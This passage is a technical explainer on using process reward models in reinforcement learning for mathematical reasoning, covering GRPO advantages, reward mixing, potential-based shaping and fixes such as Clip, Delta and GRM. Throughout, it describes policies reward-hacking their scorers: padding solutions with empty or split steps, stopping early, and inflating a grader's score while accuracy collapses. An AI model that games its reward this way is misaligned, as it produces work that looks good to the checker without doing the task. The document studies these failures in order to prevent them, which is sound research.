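In the version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* tried with step rewards, the PRM scores every step of every solution in the group. The algorithm standardises each score by subtracting the mean of all these scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and all later steps, with no discounting.

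*VeriGate* reverses the order by first adding up the raw scores from each step onwards, then standardising these totals over all steps in the group. To compare the two orders, suppose the group consists of Ana's failed solution and a second solution that starts with the same two steps, then correctly gets 8 and 4. The second solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Step | Standardise, then sum: wrong solution | Right solution | Sum, then standardise: wrong solution | Right solution |
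|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.27 | 2.27 | 0.61 | 1.81 |
| 2 | −3.02 | 1.51 | −0.29 | 0.91 |
| 3 | −3.40 | 1.13 | −1.08 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1.51 | 0.38 | −1.28 | −0.79 |

These are large differences for what looks like a detail of implementation. *DeepSeekMath*'s order gives every step of the wrong solution a negative advantage and every step of the right one a positive advantage. *VeriGate*'s order still encourages step 1 of the wrong solution, but discourages the correct final step of the right one, because its return of 0.8 is below the average return of 1.59 over all positions. (*VeriGate* itself would not use step scores for this group. It turns to the PRM only when every solution in the group has a wrong answer.)

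The first row also shows how comparing solutions within a group can produce step-level credit. The two solutions share their first step, and under *DeepSeekMath*'s rule its two advantages cancel. In ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for the final answer, the two solutions' advantages would likewise cancel over steps 1 and 2, leaving a net effect only from step 3. Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with only a final reward is equivalent to training with an implicit PRM based on sampled continuations. Such training can therefore provide step-level credit, and the amount depends on how much text the rollouts share.

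### Collapsing the scores into one number

A simpler method combines the step scores into one reward for the whole solution and runs ordinary GRPO. For Ana's pens, that reward could be the lowest score (0.2), the product (0.04) or the mean (0.55). All four steps then get the same advantage, so the information that step 3 was the bad one is lost. According to *PRPO* (2026), most work that combines PRMs with algorithms that have no value network still gives each solution only one reward.

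A collapsed score can still help, because it distinguishes between solutions with the same final answer. But the PRM is then used to check the answer, which a program does better. *VeriGate* compares the product of the step scores with the correctness of the answer on several test sets. They match reasonably well on MATH-500, but on the harder DAPO-MATH-17k many correct solutions get low products. With either a product or a minimum, one misjudged step can also give a good solution a low score.

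In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues use a weighted average to try to keep more of the detail. To compute the weights, the method gives each step a value Q, equal to its score plus a bonus that falls from 1 for the first step to 0.5 by the fourth. For each step i, it averages all the scores, weighting the score of step j in proportion to exp(QᵢQⱼ/T), with T set to 0.3. It then averages the results over all i and divides by a number that grows slowly with the number of steps.

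The weights depend on the scores and positions of all the steps, but the output is still one number. Because Q rises with the score, high-scoring steps get the most weight. Before the division for length, the weighted average is 0.86 for Ana's failed solution, far above the plain mean of 0.55, and 0.89 for the correct solution. The weighting here almost removes the difference between a solution with a serious error and one without. Standardising the rewards within the group could magnify the difference again, but Li and colleagues combine the PRM reward with rewards for accuracy and format in a ratio of 3 to 4 to 1, so the accuracy reward would dominate here.

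In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method nonetheless raised accuracy faster than using the minimum, mean or maximum score. It also made solutions shorter, while the other three made them longer. A second model of the same size improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difference of only two or three questions. Because the reward also included checked answers and a length penalty, this gain doesn't show that the weighting gives better credit to individual steps.

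### Mixing rewards before standardising

Most training runs that use a PRM also reward the right answer, and often the right format. The easy way to combine these rewards is to add them and standardise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this loses information. Suppose the policy writes two solutions, each scored by two rewards worth 0 or 1. If the first solution earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the standardised advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second solution earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference. GDPO instead standardises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. It then rescales the advantages over the whole batch to keep the size of the updates stable.

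*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes two more problems with a shared standard deviation. The reward with the largest scale dominates it, so differences in the smaller rewards nearly vanish. And if two rewards move in opposite directions, the totals can be almost equal, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns noise into large advantages. With totals of 1.00 and 0.98, for instance, the two solutions get advantages as far apart as if one had succeeded and the other failed.

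Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (PASS), treat this as one of three faults in adding step scores to GRPO. They call it channel contamination, meaning that the process, outcome and format rewards distort one another when the algorithm standardises them as one pool. Suppose a right answer to Ana's problem earns 3 points and correct formatting earns 1, and both of the solutions have the right format. The pool contains eight step scores, two outcome rewards (0 and 3) and two format rewards (1 and 1). Its mean is 0.88 and its standard deviation is 0.71, compared with 0.70 and 0.26 for the step scores alone.

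| Step score | Standardised with other step scores only | Standardised in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 0.3 | −1.51 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 | −1.89 | −0.96 |

A step that the PRM scored at 0.8, better than average, now has a negative value, and the penalty for the actual error has halved. Both changes happened only because the developer chose to give 3 points for a right answer. Wang and colleagues fix this by standardising the three kinds of reward separately within each group, a method they call Advantage Fusion.

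Several other groups have reached much the same solution. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) standardise process and outcome rewards separately in their method, Process-Aware Policy Optimisation. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), on models that operate graphical interfaces, standardises the final rewards across solutions and the step rewards across all steps in the group, then adds the step rewards, scaled by an adjustable weight, to the final rewards. It does not sum later step rewards, so each action's process credit depends only on its own reward. Cheng and colleagues also keep the two kinds of reward in separate terms with separate baselines, but do not divide by a standard deviation.

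Separate standardisation can amplify noise, because it gives each kind of reward about the same spread whether or not its differences mean anything. If all the step scores in a group lie between 0.88 and 0.92, the differences are probably noise, but after standardising they are as large as the difference between right and wrong answers. A developer can reduce the weight of the step scores, but a fixed weight reduces them equally in groups where the PRM has found a real error and groups where it has not.

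The second fault PASS addresses is resolution mismatch, where the process signal varies on a different scale from the decisions that deserve credit. One deduction may extend over several scored segments, or one segment may contain several deductions. The proposed fix, Chunk-by-Value, groups neighbouring text with similar values into chunks and gives each chunk one level of credit. The third fault, the cumulative trap, comes from summing later scores, which can make solutions too long if the scores tend to be positive, or too short if they tend to be negative. PASS replaces the sum with an average per unit of length. Wang and colleagues tested the three fixes together on mathematics, using a PRM, and on questions that require combining several facts, using a step signal derived from a teacher model. First-attempt accuracy rose in every setting they tried.

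## How adding up step scores changes the length of solutions

PRM scores normally lie between 0 and 1, so when an algorithm adds them up, every extra step raises the total. Suppose the policy inserts two empty steps, "Let us think carefully" and "Now we can continue", between steps 2 and 3 of its failed solution to Ana's problem. Neither contains a mistake, and the PRM gives each 0.9. With γ = 1, the total rises from 2.2 to 4.0. The answer is still wrong, but the solution now has a higher total than the correct four-step solution, whose scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 add up to 3.4.

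The empty steps have returns of 2.3 and 1.4. With a baseline of 1.0, both have positive advantages, so the update makes them more likely. The return of step 2 also rises, from 1.3 to 3.1, because the empty steps come after it.

Discounting reduces the gain from adding filler steps but doesn't eliminate it. With γ = 0.9, an endless run of filler steps that each score 0.9 has a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, about three times that of the correct solution.

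### Why the zero point matters

Subtracting 1 from every score changes the failed solution's scores to −0.1, −0.2, −0.8 and −0.7, for a total of −1.8. Stopping after step 1 gives a total of −0.1, which is higher than the correct solution's −0.6. Unless there is also a reward for the right answer, the policy gets the highest total by writing as little as possible.

Subtracting 1 removed no information about the steps, and any two four-step solutions still rank in the same order. Adding a constant c to every score adds c × n to the total of a solution with n steps. This doesn't affect the ranking of solutions of equal length, but it can change which length the policy should prefer. A finished solution earns nothing more, so another step is worth writing only if its score is above 0. PRM training does not ensure that 0 separates steps worth writing from steps that are worse than stopping, because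 the labels 0 and 1 only mark steps as bad or good.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve the problem either. A constant baseline lowers the return of a padded solution and an unpadded one by the same amount, so the padded one stays 1.8 ahead.

Researchers saw summed rewards change the length of an agent's behavior before anyone trained language models on step scores. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied imitation learning, where a classifier rewards an agent such as a simulated robot for behaving like an expert. One common formula makes every reward positive, which encourages the agent to loop near the expert's path. In their smallest example, the expert reaches the goal in two moves. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, that route earns about 0.77, while an agent that makes the first move, goes back and repeats it before finishing earns about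 1.06, even though the backward move earns nothing. When rewards were mostly negative, agents often ended the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that the sign of the reward affected episode length in simple simulated tasks. With positive rewards, agents never learned the task and always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode, but when there were other ways, they led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate. A language model can end its solution at any token, so it resembles the agents that could end an episode without completing the task.

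### The experiment of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues established the problem for language models experimentally. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH. The PRM started from the same model and learned from hard labels, with eight continuations for each step. The reward was the sum of the step scores, plus 5 for a right answer, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Six filler steps scored 0.9 each would therefore add 5.4 to the reward, more than a right answer adds.

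| Reward | Passes through the training questions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 24.90% |
| Right answer only | 5 | 30.58% |
| Right answer and a learned score for the whole solution | 5 | 30.57% |
| Right answer and raw step scores | 1 | 11.16% |
| Right answer and standardised step scores | 2 | 29.66% |
| Right answer and standardised step scores | 5 | 12.36% |

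A single pass of training with raw step scores left the model much worse than before, and the number of steps and the length of its solutions rose sharply. The run with a learned score for the whole solution is a useful control because that score also came from a neural network, but the policy received it only once per solution. Length and accuracy in that run stayed close to those of the run rewarded only for right answers.

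One of the resulting solutions, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, opened with steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which contain no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The labelling method may explain these scores. A completer that can solve the problem can still solve it after an empty step, so the empty step gets the label 1.

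Further on, the steps shrank to single words and an emoji, with scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The return for the whole solution was 146.42, which requires at least 147 steps because no step can score more than 1. Gao and colleagues conclude that the PRM could not recognise meaningless repetition as poor, but this is true only of the opening steps, since the PRM gave the last ones low scores. Adding those steps still increased the return, because 0.12 is more than the policy would have received by stopping. If a more accurate PRM had given them 0.05, the total would still have grown, but more slowly.

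Gao and colleagues also measured the incentive without any training. They padded a correct solution by adding nonsense such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the final sentence that states the answer. They compared the return of each padded version with that of the original. Under raw step scores, the nonsense and the repeated middle step greatly increased the return.

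The standardised variant, which followed the recipe in *DeepSeekMath*, delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Standardising moves the zero to the average score, so a step raises the total only if it scores above average. Filler steps can still do this. When the padded version of Ana's failed solution is grouped with the correct one, the ten scores have a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Each filler step is still worth +0.64, and the failed solution's total is −1.76, compared with −2.27 without the filler.

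Other step-reward runs have failed in related ways. Cheng and colleagues found that training collapsed almost at the start when they assigned credit by summing step rewards. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that 44.1% of a video-editing agent's rollouts were cut off with a fixed process reward, compared with 0.3% without one.

### Length penalties and normalisation

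An obvious response is to penalize length. Gao and colleagues tried two standard ways of doing this on their padded solutions, but not in training.

A length penalty subtracts something from the score of each step. The paper describes the penalty as constant, although its formula multiplies it by the step's number, so later steps lose more. A constant penalty is the same as the offset. With a penalty of 0.5, the two filler steps in Ana's solution still add 0.8 to the total. With a penalty of 0.95, the filler steps lower the total, but so does every real step, since none scores above 0.9. No constant can separate filler from useful work if the PRM gives both the same score. In the test, the length penalty still gave high returns to nonsense and to repeated middle steps, and it favoured the repeated final sentence once there were enough copies.

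Length normalisation divides a solution's total score by its number of steps, giving an average. Padding then raises the score whenever the filler scores above the average of the other steps. Two filler steps raise the average of Ana's failed solution from 0.55 to 0.67. With more than 24, it passes 0.85, the average of the correct solution. Stopping early can also raise the average, since a solution with only step 1 averages 0.9. In Gao and colleagues' test, the padded solution scored higher under normalisation after enough repetitions of the final sentence.

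These tests show that padding increases a reward, but they don't prove that a policy would learn to pad. The PASS method also averages over length, and it raised accuracy in real training runs. Gao and colleagues later capped the scores and took differences between them, which kept the total bounded and made training stable.

Any scheme that counts steps also depends on how the solution is divided into steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) has the policy label its own steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and acknowledges that the policy could collect more reward by splitting a large step into many small ones. For example, it could split "Four pens at 3 dollars cost 12 dollars" into "There are four pens", "Each costs 3 dollars" and "Together they cost 12 dollars". If every step scores 0.9, this raises the total for the same reasoning from 0.9 to 2.7. Splitting is harder to penalise than filler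 because every sentence is true and relevant.

### Stopping early

Negative step rewards remove the incentive to pad, but they encourage giving up. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty for each step can trap training in a poor policy, because the model may end its answer early to avoid further penalties. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each step has a penalty of 0.05. A model that solves a four-step problem 10% of the time gets an average reward of 0.1 minus 0.2 in penalties, or −0.1, so it does better by stopping at once and getting 0. If it learned to solve the problem every time, it would get 0.8, but it may stop trying before it learns to.

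Fatemi and colleagues add that no single per-step penalty suits every problem. At 0.05 per step, a 30-step solution loses 1.5, which is more than the reward for a right answer, even for a policy that always succeeds. A penalty of 0.01 would fix this, but it would deduct only 0.1 for ten needless steps on an easy problem. They did not test this argument in an experiment of their own. They think discounting does less harm, though it can also shrink the reward for a distant right answer too much.

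Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, account for differences between problems by comparing each solution with the shortest correct one in its group. A correct answer scores 1, minus 0.01 for every paragraph beyond that minimum. A wrong answer gets no credit for being short. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the length of solutions to MATH-500 by about two thirds at roughly the same accuracy. But late in training the model began to merge several steps into one paragraph, so Wu and colleagues ended training once solutions stopped getting shorter. They counted paragraphs partly because a per-token penalty can lead a model to drop its reasoning late in training and write only the answer.

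*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a solution's length penalty among its steps according to how much each contributes, measured by the increase in the policy's own probability of the correct answer. A step gets credit only if it raises that probability above its previous peak, so repeating an earlier step should earn nothing.

Multiplying step scores also favours short solutions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the logarithm of a score below 1 is negative, so each such step lowers the total. In the correct solution to Ana's problem, the first step scores 0.9, but the product of all the step scores is 0.52. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PSPO* that the policy therefore tends to write fewer steps. To correct this, they take the nth root of the product for a solution of n steps, then multiply the result by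 a Weibull curve, which can favour a moderate number of steps. The developer then has to set the preferred length explicitly through the curve's parameters.

### Longer solutions without adding up scores

Solutions can also get longer without step scores. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every solution received a final reward of −0.5. That reward was the same at any length, but the solutions still got longer. They attribute this to PPO concentrating the penalty on the last tokens when λ is below 1, then averaging the loss over the whole solution. With λ = 0.95, the average penalty per token is about 0.1 for a 100-token solution and 0.01 for a 1,000-token one. A rise in length during training is therefore weak evidence of padding unless it is compared with a run without step scores, as in Gao and colleagues'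 experiment.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, derive a different result for GRPO with a final reward only. A positive advantage on any token before the end makes the policy more likely to continue at that point, and a positive advantage on the marker that ends the text makes it more likely to stop. Adding these effects over a group of N solutions gives a net pressure towards longer text of

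N × σ × (average length of right solutions − average length of wrong solutions)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. By this measure, GRPO lengthens solutions only if the right ones are already longer than the wrong ones.

Giving credit for correct steps can also make solutions longer. In Cliff, a second language model finds the first mistake in each wrong solution, and the algorithm treats the text before the mistake more favourably than the text after it. Han and colleagues varied how much credit the text before the mistake received. With no extra positive credit, a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 65.66% accuracy on four mathematics test sets and used 1,506 tokens per solution. When that text got as much credit as a fully correct solution, accuracy fell to 63.98% and length rose to 1,959 tokens. Half as much credit did not make solutions longer. Han and colleagues suggest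 that with full credit, the policy could gain by writing more safe but uninformative steps before attempting a hard one. They also treat any solution that reaches the length limit as wrong from its first token, because otherwise the policy could earn credit for solutions that reached the limit before making a mistake.

The scorer may also overrate long text, in which case even a single bounded score can make solutions longer. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using only a language model's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the reasoning as a whole. Accuracy on OlympiadBench reached 44.0% in the first 300 updates, and then the solutions became much longer. After update 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates, while the average grade rose to the maximum of 1.

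## Score differences, clipping and shaping that preserves the best policy

When step scores are summed, a policy can raise its total reward by adding filler steps with positive scores. An alternative is to reward the change in score from one step to the next. A filler step that leaves the score at 0.9 then gets zero reward, and a policy that raises the score and lets it fall back gains nothing overall.

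Reinforcement learning researchers met a similar problem in the 1990s, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

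Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general solution. They assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. For a language model, a state is a prefix. They then add the following to the reward for each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the prefix before the step and s′ is the prefix after it. They proved that this addition, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the potentials are. For the bicycle, with γ = 1, driving away from the goal would subtract exactly as much reward as driving towards it had added, so the added rewards over a full circle would sum to zero. They also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some tasks.

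### The proof and the end of the solution

A written solution always ends, which makes the proof short. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the discounted shaping rewards over N steps:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The sum runs from t = 0 to N − 1. Each potential in the middle is added once, when the solution reaches that prefix, and subtracted once, when the solution leaves it, so only the first and last potentials remain. Φ(s₀) depends only on the question, which the policy cannot change. If Φ is also zero for every finished solution, shaping changes the total of every solution to a question by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that the average reward of every policy also shifts by the same amount, so shaping preserves nearly optimal policies too.

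The potential at the end has to be zero because the policy chooses where it ends up. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. If the start has a potential of 0 and γ = 1, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the ending that earns no reward. In written reasoning, every finished solution is a different ending, and a PRM score used as the potential becomes a learned reward for the whole solution if it isn't set to zero there. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), for example, the potential is a learned score for the reasoning so far, and the bare question has a potential of zero. The differences therefore add up to the score of the finished response, and Grześ shows that this kind of term can change the best policy.

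To apply shaping to the problem about Ana's pens, let each prefix's potential be the PRM's score for its last step. Suppose the question alone, before any steps, has a potential of 0.7.

| Step | Potential before | Score after | Difference | Difference with Φ = 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 (error) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
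| 4 (builds on the error) | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | −0.4 | −0.7 |

The correct solution, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, gets +0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.9, which also add up to −0.7. The failed solution with two filler steps gets the same total, and would even with two hundred. If a right answer earns 1, the correct solution totals 0.3 and every failed one totals −0.7, regardless of its length or how highly the PRM rates its steps.

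### Shaping as a baseline

The last step of the correct solution gets −0.9, which looks unfair. However, its return also includes the reward for the right answer, which brings it to 0.1. With γ = 1, the return of any step under exact shaping is the final reward minus the potential of the prefix before that step:

| Step | Return, correct solution | Return, failed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
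| 2 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

A step cannot affect the potential of the text before it, so that potential acts as a baseline. A baseline that depends only on earlier text changes the noise in the updates but not their average. An algorithm that credits each step with the full return therefore gets the same average update from exact shaping as from rewarding only the final answer.

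Less noise can still make learning much faster. Klassen notes that if the potential of each state equalled the best achievable return from it, learning would be easy, because the reward for each move would show at once whether it was a mistake. But in the table above, the failed solution's full returns do not single out step 3. To do that, an algorithm has to give less weight to later rewards. If it credits each step only with its own difference, step 3 stands out at −0.6. The credit is then only as good as the potentials, though, and the cancellation in the proof no longer corrects their errors. (In this example, step 2 gets −0.1 for a correct statement.)

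*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which studies models that write computer-checked proofs, uses shaping as a model of what good step credit should look like. It claims no formal guarantee, because the true value of each state is unknown. If the potential were an increasing function of that value, the differences in potential between steps would be positive while the proof was sound, negative at the first error and zero afterwards.

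### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues, whose policy had learned to write long strings of empty steps, proposed two changes to the rewards. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

With a suitable threshold, most steps get 0 and only low-scoring steps get a penalty. Filler steps with high scores get no reward, and the low-scoring one-word steps now get a penalty.

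The second change, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. This is easy to confuse with potential-based shaping, which subtracts the *previous* score. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets no step reward because the check on the final answer already covers it. In a solution with K steps, the step rewards from step k onwards add up to

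(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + r_K₋₁ = rₖ

Every step but the last is therefore credited with its own score alone, plus the reward for the final answer. It is as if γ were 0 for the step scores and 1 for the answer. For Ana's pens, with η = 0.7 and leaving out the reward for the answer, the results are:

| Step | PRM score | Return with Clip | Reward with Delta | Return with Delta | Return with Clip, then Delta |
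|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 (error) | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 (builds on the error) | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clip on its own blames the first two steps for what came later. The combination penalises only the step with the error.

Neither Clip nor Delta guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Under Clip, a policy that is likely to fail can avoid penalties by stopping early, although Gao and colleagues' reward of 5 for a right answer is a strong incentive to continue. Under Delta, the total for a solution is the score of its first step plus the answer reward. Suppose one opening step scores 0.9 and leads to a right answer 60% of the time, while another scores 0.5 and leads to one 65% of the time. With an answer reward of 5, the average totals are 3.9 and 3.75, so Delta favors the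 first opening even though it leads to a right answer less often.

Delta also leaves the model an incentive to delay finishing its solution. An empty step with a score of 0.9 has a return of 0.9 plus the answer reward, whereas the final step has only the answer reward. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive, because the PRM can then add at most 0 to any step's return.

Both methods prevented the collapse that raw step scores had caused in training. These are the results on MATH for the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy after five passes through the training questions. Greedy accuracy is measured when the policy always picks the most probable token, and sampled accuracy when it draws tokens at random.

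| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Right answer and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Right answer and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Right answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The best greedy result is 0.86 percentage points above the result of training on right answers alone, or 43 more correct answers on the 5,000-question MATH test set. Two equally good models tested on separate sets of that size would often differ by as much, even without variation between training runs.

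The results for other models make it more likely that the benefit is real, though small. Gao and colleagues compared the two rewards on six models from Alibaba with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Adding the clipped differences raised greedy accuracy on five of them, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and lowered it by 0.4 points on the sixth. Sampled accuracy rose on all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts barely changed. So the PRM seems to have made the policies slightly more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

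### Rewarding progress under a second policy

Delta stops the policy from accumulating scores but keeps the PRM's judgement of each step as the thing to reward. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should instead measure the change in the probability of reaching the right answer. They measure this change with a separate model, the *prover*, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. The credit for a step is then

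Q + α × (prover's success rate after the step − its success rate before the step)

where Q is the policy's own probability of success after the step and α is an adjustable weight. During training, a network called a process advantage verifier predicts the prover's success rates, so the prover does not have to finish every solution.

The prover has to differ from the policy, or the second term adds no information. If they were the same, that term would be the change in the policy's own success rate, which is the advantage that ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates from final answers. Adding it again multiplies the update by 1 + α without changing its direction.

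A very weak prover fails from almost every prefix, and a very strong one succeeds from almost every prefix, even after a useless or mistaken step, so the success rate of either hardly changes. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with provers that make K attempts and keep a right answer if they find one. If one attempt by the policy succeeds with probability Q, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ.

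| Policy's success rate after a good and a bad step | Gap for the policy | Gap for a prover with K = 4 | Gap for a prover with K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 2% | 8 points | 27 points | 49 points |
| 50% and 30% | 20 points | 18 points | about 0.001 points |

On hard problems, extra attempts make the difference between the steps clearer. On easier ones they hide it.

Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one idealised update improves the policy. The bound increases with the variance of the prover's changes across the steps that the policy might write, and decreases if the prover tends to favour steps that hurt the policy. It does not require the prover to be stronger than the policy. When the researchers used verifiers to guide a search for solutions, a 27-billion-parameter policy did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with one of its own size.

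The first test of the idea was a toy task in which a small network had to write a sequence containing a hidden pattern and was rewarded only for the complete pattern. With the prover's progress added to the reward, training needed about a tenth as many samples, and the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates. Only provers of intermediate strength helped.

The main experiments used two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on MATH. Each verifier learned from over 300,000 prefixes, with 20 sampled continuations for each. Training with progress rewards raised accuracy by 11 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. Both gains were over 7 points larger than those from outcome rewards alone. Training with progress rewards also reached the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter starting model was the best prover for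 both policies, even though each policy surpassed it within a few updates.

For the smaller model, the chance of finding at least one right answer in N attempts was also over 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards, for every N up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained on outcomes alone did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, since the prover can still reward a promising step in a solution that ends in a wrong answer.

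These gains are much larger than Gao and colleagues', but the results are only roughly comparable because the models, algorithms and verifiers all differ. Setlur and colleagues also limited solutions to 512 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models write. They used a validation set to choose α, settling on 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, though most values between 0.5 and 6 beat outcome rewards alone. They did not test updating the prover during training, and they have no automatic way to find a good prover as the policy changes.

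Their method also depends on departing from the theorem of Ng and colleagues. The prover's success rate is a potential. If each step got credit for all later changes in that rate as well as its own, the sum would be the final result minus the prover's success rate before the step, which is the outcome reward with a different baseline. Crediting each step only with its own change adds new information, but it can favour the wrong step. Suppose one step leaves the policy with a 60% chance of success and the prover's success rate unchanged, while another leaves the policy with a 50% chance and raises the prover's success rate by 10 points. With α = 5, the credits are 0.6 and 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.0, so training favours the second step even though it is worse for the policy.

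### Correcting the total

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, try to guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy with any PRM. Their simpler method, a form of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts a solution's mean step score from each of its step scores. Each solution's adjusted scores then sum to zero, so only the verifiable reward can make one solution's total higher than another's.

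The mean score of Ana's failed solution is 0.55, so the adjusted scores are +0.35, +0.25, −0.35 and −0.25. The correct solution has a mean of 0.85, so its adjusted scores alternate between +0.05 and −0.05. Adding filler steps changes the individual adjusted scores but not their total.

The proof concerns total reward, but some algorithms give separate credit to each step. They leave earlier rewards out of a step's return because a step normally cannot affect them. With GRM, however, a higher score on the last step raises the mean, which lowers the adjusted score of every earlier step. The algorithm ignores those losses when it credits the last step, whose own score minus the mean still rises. Delta has the same feature, because each score also lowers the reward for the step before. An algorithm that compares only totals can't learn from GRM's adjusted scores, because they always add up to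 zero.

The second method adapts ADOPS, which *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduced for reinforcement learning in general. It changes the PRM's rewards only when they would put a wrong solution level with or above a right one. Let U* be a reference value for the total PRM reward available from the current prefix. If the final answer is right, the method raises the solution's PRM total to U* if it is lower, so adding the reward of 1 for a right answer gives at least 1 + U*. If the answer is wrong, the method caps the PRM total slightly below 1 + U*. For example, if U* is 3.4, a right solution gets at least 4.4, and a wrong one padded to a total of 5.8 drops to just under 4.4. This keeps more of the PRM's information than subtracting the mean does, but the correction can be calculated only after the solution is finished and checked.

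Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects. Each step is labeled 1 or −1, and each solution has a right or wrong answer. They added up each solution's rewards and compared the total with the highest total for the same question. A wrong solution with the highest total is a false positive, and a right solution below the highest total is a false negative.

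| Solutions | Original step labels | Delta | GRM or ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, highest total (false positive) | 3.2% | 13.5% | none |
| Right, lower total (false negative) | 44.8% | 0.6% | none |
| Right, highest total | 7.4% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| Wrong, lower total | 44.6% | 34.2% | 47.8% |

With the original labels, about 86% of the right solutions are false negatives, meaning that their total is below the highest. This figure overstates the problem because it includes right solutions that lose to another right solution with more good steps. A policy that learned to write the longer solution would still be right. The false positives are more worrying, because in those cases the labels favour a wrong answer.

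Under Delta, only the first step's label and the final answer affect the total, so a right solution with a good first step always gets a higher total than a wrong one. Many of the false positives in Delta's 13.5% are therefore probably wrong solutions to questions with no right solution in the dataset. They still show that Delta can make some wrong answers more rewarding than others.

The zeros for GRM and ADOPS follow from how Forbes and colleagues built the methods, and confirm that the formulas rank existing solutions as intended. Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy with either method, so this analysis does not show whether the adjusted rewards help a model learn or whether the model would find another weakness in them.

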